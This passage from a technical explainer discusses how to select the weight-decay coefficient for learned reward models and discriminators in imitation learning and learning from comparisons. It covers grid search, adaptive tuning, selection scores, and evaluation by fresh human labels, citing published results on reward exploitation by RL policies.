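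### Grid search

A grid search has four steps:

1. List a few candidate values for each setting. For λ, developers usually go up in factors of ten, such as 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.
2. Train one reward network for every combination of values, always on the same data.
3. Give each network a selection score.
4. Keep the combination with the best score.

The number of networks multiplies with every setting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tried two learning rates, weight decay on or off, three lengths of training, two depths and two widths, which makes 48 combinations. The search covered four tasks and two kinds of network, one that learned a whole reward and one that learned a correction to an existing reward. With one run per combination, that is 384 networks. The selection score was the loss on held-out comparisons, and these settings won:

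| Task | Correction: learning rate | Correction: decay | Whole reward: learning rate | Whole reward: decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic control | 0.001 | off | 0.0001 | off |
| Glucose monitoring | 0.0001 | off | 0.0001 | on |
| Traffic | 0.0001 | on | 0.001 | off |
| Gridworld | 0.0001 | on | 0.0001 | on |

Decay was selected in four of the eight searches, which is about what chance would produce if it made no difference to held-out loss, so the split doesn't show that some tasks need decay and others don't. The table also omits the coefficient used when decay was on. The paper used PyTorch's defaults for the Adam settings it didn't search, but the default coefficient is 0, so it can't be the missing value.

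A full grid search soon requires too many runs. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) instead sampled 1,000 random combinations of settings per task. For each value of each setting, it averaged the success rate over the better half of the runs with that value, then picked the best value of each setting separately. That would be risky for λ and the learning rate, because AdamW's shrinkage depends on their product. If a high λ works only with a low learning rate and a low λ only with a high one, the values picked separately can work badly together.

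Another option is a program such as Optuna, which uses the scores of earlier trials to select the next values to try. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) built a reward by summing a series of discriminators, and used Optuna to tune them separately for each task and method. Optuna could set the L2 coefficient anywhere from 0 to 1. Of the eight values it chose, two were 0, five were below one millionth, and the largest was 0.000244. It also set dropout to 7% or less in every case.

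The discriminators needed little regularisation, since each task had 8,000 demonstrations of behaviour that only two or five numbers described. The exact coefficients mean very little, because a penalty of 0.00000006 has practically the same effect as none and Optuna's choice between them was essentially arbitrary.

The spacing of the grid matters when searching for a decay coefficient. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (2022) tried L2 coefficients of 0, 1 and 10 in an imitation-learning experiment where the network represented the policy, not a reward. A coefficient of 0 worked best for both of its models, but the search could not have found a benefit at 0.001 because it tried nothing between 0 and 1.

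### Why the best value varies

Theory gives an exact answer in one simple case. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of its inputs, the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and each of $n$ training examples gives the true reward plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the loss is half the average squared error plus the usual $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the best coefficient is

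$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}.$$

The best λ is smaller with more data and larger with more noise. It also depends on the scale of the inputs. Changing a distance from metres to centimetres makes the input 100 times larger, so the weights need to be 100 times smaller. This divides $\tau^2$ by 10,000 and so multiplies the best λ by 10,000.

Neural networks trained on comparisons won't follow this formula exactly, but the same factors should raise or lower λ. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* fits this pattern. Its discriminator had no L2 penalty in simulation and a coefficient of 0.001 in the real-robot experiment, where the only demonstration was a 240-step recording with sensor noise.

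Network width also changes the effect of a given λ. At λ = 10, AdamW's rough limit on the norm of the output layer rises from 0.8 with 64 hidden units to 1.6 with 256. Keeping the limit at 0.8 in the wider network would require λ = 20.

The learning rate can matter even more, as Tien and colleagues' settings show. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay coarsely, using only their medium dataset of 7,140 comparisons to save computing time, and picked the values with the best held-out performance. They chose λ = 0.0001 for both Reacher and Feeding, but a learning rate of 0.01 for Reacher and 0.001 for Feeding. With PyTorch's AdamW, weight decay would shrink the weights at each step by one part in a million for Reacher and one part in ten million for Feeding.

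Training lasted for at most 100 passes through the data, and their pseudocode processes one comparison at a time. If every comparison triggered an update, an otherwise unchanged weight would lose at most this much:

| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 7,140 | 51% | 7% |
| 52,326 | 99.5% | 41% |

With λ fixed, a larger dataset means more training steps and therefore more total shrinkage, but by the formula above, more data requires less regularisation. In the linear case, increasing the dataset from 780 to 52,326 comparisons would reduce the best λ by a factor of 67.

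These percentages depend on the software, because some implementations of weight decay shrink the weights by λ at each step instead of by λ times the learning rate. With λ = 0.0001, a weight would then halve in about 6,900 steps on either task, compared with 693,000 for Reacher and 6.9 million for Feeding under PyTorch's AdamW. Tien and colleagues write only that they used Adam with weight decay, which in PyTorch can also mean an L2 penalty. Anyone copying a published λ needs to know the learning rate, the number of steps and the implementation.

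Many developers don't tune λ. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), on learning from good and bad demonstrations, adjusts two settings specific to its method for each of 18 datasets but keeps weight decay at 0.001 throughout. This is reasonable if λ hardly affects the results, but checking that would require trying other values.

### Adjusting λ during training

Christiano and colleagues adjusted λ while the reward model trained instead of running a grid search. Ibarz and colleagues used the same scheme and published the details. They held out 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons and tracked the ratio of the loss on these to the loss on the training comparisons. They raised λ by 0.1% per training step when the ratio was above 1.5, lowered it by 0.1% per step when the ratio was below 1.1, and otherwise left it unchanged.

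(The odd-looking share probably comes from Christiano and colleagues' ensemble. Each model trained on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. Such a sample misses about 1/e of them.)

λ starts at 0.0001, so one step could go like this:

| Training loss | Validation loss | Ratio | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.0001001 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.0001 |
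| 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.0000999 |

Each step changes λ only slightly, but the changes compound, so λ can change tenfold in about 2,300 steps. Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model for 6,250 steps after each round of policy training, enough for λ to change about 500-fold.

The rule needs only one training run and, unlike a fixed coefficient, can adapt as comparisons accumulate. It allows some overfitting by design, since it leaves the coefficient unchanged when the validation loss is 40% above the training loss.

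Ties can cause the rule to weaken the penalty even when the model is overfitting. If 80% of comparisons are ties, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.56 (0.55 from the ties and 0.01 from the 10% error rate that Ibarz and colleagues assumed). Suppose the training loss is 0.58 and the validation loss is 0.63. The ratio of validation loss to training loss is 1.09, so the rule weakens the penalty. But the validation loss is 0.065 above the minimum and the training loss is only 0.015 above it, a sign of considerable overfitting. Subtracting the minimum from both losses before taking the ratio would fix this.

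Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had many ties and were two of the three games in which policies badly exploited the frozen reward model. A record of λ during training would show whether the rule had relaxed the penalty in those two games.

A more basic limitation is that the rule responds only to a gap between training and validation loss. Tien and colleagues' reward model for Reacher had almost the same accuracy in training (0.954) and validation (0.956), so the rule would probably have kept lowering λ, even though the arm learned to spin when trained on that reward.

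### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out accuracy and held-out loss are the obvious scores for a reward model because they need no policy training. They can identify a λ that is far too large, since the model then fits even comparisons like those in its training data badly, but they are much less useful for predicting which of several reasonable values will give a reward model that remains reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

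In the earlier example, where the true reward is $-|x|$ and the data contain only positive $x$, decay could gradually remove a harmful slope on the negative side. The held-out score would not reflect this improvement, because no held-out comparison involves negative $x$. If decay also makes the fit on the positive side slightly worse, λ = 0 will score best.

Tien and colleagues found that held-out accuracy can be only loosely related to the true return of the resulting policy. They varied the amount of data rather than λ, but the selection problem is the same. Each cell gives held-out accuracy, then the policy's true return.

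| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.939 / −13.3 | 0.962 / −11.9 | 0.966 / −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.891 / −153.0 | 0.960 / −45.4 | 0.976 / −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.869 / −56.6 | 0.918 / −68.0 | 0.928 / −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.921 / −5,496 | 0.937 / −6,272 | 0.943 / −747 | 178.6 |

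Choosing the reward model by accuracy always selects the one trained on the largest dataset. On three tasks, this is the best choice of the three dataset sizes, although every policy was still far worse than one trained on the true reward. On Reacher, the most accurate reward model produced by far the lowest return, although its success rate was slightly higher than the others', but still poor.

The differences in accuracy between candidate values of λ can also be too small to trust. With 1,770 test comparisons and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so a 0.3-point difference may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because those comparisons reuse the same 60 trajectories.

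### Why the learned reward is a poor score

Another easy option is to train a policy against each reward model and keep the λ whose policy gets the highest learned reward. One problem is that decay tends to shrink the scale of the reward, so this score tends to favour weak decay, even when the reward models rank behaviour identically.

Standardising the rewards removes that bias, but a policy still gets a high score for exploiting an error. In Feeding, for example, moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding the person.

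With a discriminator, the bias can run in the opposite direction. If λ is large enough to hold $D$ at 0.5 everywhere, the policy receives GAIL's reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it does. A perfect imitator receives the same reward from an ideal discriminator. An imperfect policy receives less from a discriminator that detects its flaws, so choosing λ by learned reward could favour a discriminator that has learned nothing.

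### Why true return flatters the results

Most benchmark studies select hyperparameters by true return or success rate. The λ = 10 from Orsini and colleagues' sweep came from such a comparison. Some of the same researchers criticised this practice that year in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021). They argued that anyone who had the true reward could train the policy on it directly and would not need imitation.

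Selecting by true return also hides some of the difficulty of the problem. On the Adroit hand tasks, Hussenot and colleagues found a large performance gap between imitation algorithms tuned on true return and the same algorithms tuned without it. Some policies tuned on true return beat the expert they were meant to copy, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to the selection process.

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) used Optuna to tune each algorithm on the task's reward. It evaluated every run ten times during training, averaged ten attempts each time, and reported the highest of the ten averages to Optuna. If the policy is equally good at all ten evaluations and the return of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 100, each average has a standard error of about 32. The highest of the ten will then exceed the policy's true average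 return by about 49 points on average, purely by chance.

Taking the highest evaluation also hides over-optimisation. A run that peaks early and then collapses gets the same score as one that reaches the same peak and stays there. If a regulariser's main benefit is to prevent the collapse, this score does not measure that benefit.

True return is still a legitimate score for measuring how well a method could do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used it to give competing methods their best chance. Those methods penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. On three tasks, the paper tried 28 versions of the penalty with three seeds each and kept the version with the highest true return. Results chosen this way are an upper estimate of what a developer without the true reward would get.

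### Resemblance to the expert

Hussenot and colleagues looked for a substitute for true return. They trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated control tasks, using adversarial imitation and two other algorithms, with 100 random configurations per algorithm and task. To model a developer with a limited budget, they drew 25 configurations, picked the one with the best substitute score, and checked its true return, repeating this 100 times for each algorithm and task.

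The most successful substitute was state divergence, which measures how far the states the policy visits are from those in the demonstrations. It is roughly the average distance that the points in one set of states must move to form the other, after rescaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the average return was similar to the demonstrator's.

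Comparing the policy's actions with the expert's in the same situations worked less well. Using the learned reward was usually even worse, except with one algorithm on the walking tasks. With adversarial imitation, the changing reward may make scores from different runs hard to compare.

State divergence should catch many cases of exploitation because it doesn't use the learned reward. An arm spinning far faster than in any demonstration would get a bad score however highly the discriminator rated it. But the method needs demonstrations of good behaviour, which a developer working from comparisons may not have. It also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which raw images don't provide. If the expert is mediocre, state divergence will favour a mediocre policy.

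Hussenot and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen on a task with a known reward work on other tasks. The table shows returns for adversarial imitation, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Settings chosen on | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid | 0.91 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
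| Door | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.04 |

Settings that beat the expert on Hopper failed almost completely on the other three tasks. Choosing settings on several tasks helped, but choosing them by state divergence on the target task worked better. These results are a good reason not to copy a configuration from an easy benchmark, though they don't isolate the effect of λ because they compare whole configurations.

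### Fresh labels for each coefficient

For a reward model trained on comparisons, a sounder test is to collect new human judgements of what each λ leads a policy to do:

1. Train reward models with several values of λ, including 0, and several random seeds for each.
2. Rescale the rewards to the same standard deviation, freeze them, and train a policy against each for as long as the final policy will train.
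3. Record behaviour from each policy, and ask people to compare it with behaviour from one common reference policy, without telling them which λ produced it.
4. Choose the λ whose policies win most often.
5. Collect another set of labels for the winner, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

The labels from step 3 also show whether each reward model agrees with people about its own policy's behaviour. If people dislike behaviour that the model scores highly, the policy has exploited an error in the model. If people and the model agree but the policy is still bad, the problem may be in the policy's training. Repeating step 3 at earlier points in training would show when any decline began.

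Testing five values of λ with three seeds each requires 15 reward models, which usually take little compute to train, and 15 full policy-training runs, which often take much more. With 1,600 independent comparisons per λ, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a real five-point gap would probably show up. All five values would need 8,000 labels, more than the 6,800 that Ibarz and colleagues used to train a reward model.

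At their rate of 750 labels an hour for clips under two seconds long, that takes about 11 hours. If people need 30 seconds to judge a longer recording, it takes 67 hours. Reusing recordings saves less than it seems to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from another, so 19 from each give 361 comparisons. Those comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, and one unusual trajectory affects 19 comparisons.

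A developer can reduce the work by first discarding any λ with clearly worse held-out loss. They can also save work by training one policy against a preliminary reward model, labelling its behaviour, and adding those comparisons to the held-out set for every λ. The reward-repair paper's tuning data similarly included behaviour from a policy trained on the original, flawed reward, though it also included behaviour from a policy trained on the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. Adding comparisons from one policy makes held-out loss a better test, but only of the errors that policy found. A reward model trained with a different λ may have different errors, and only a policy trained against that model is likely to find them.
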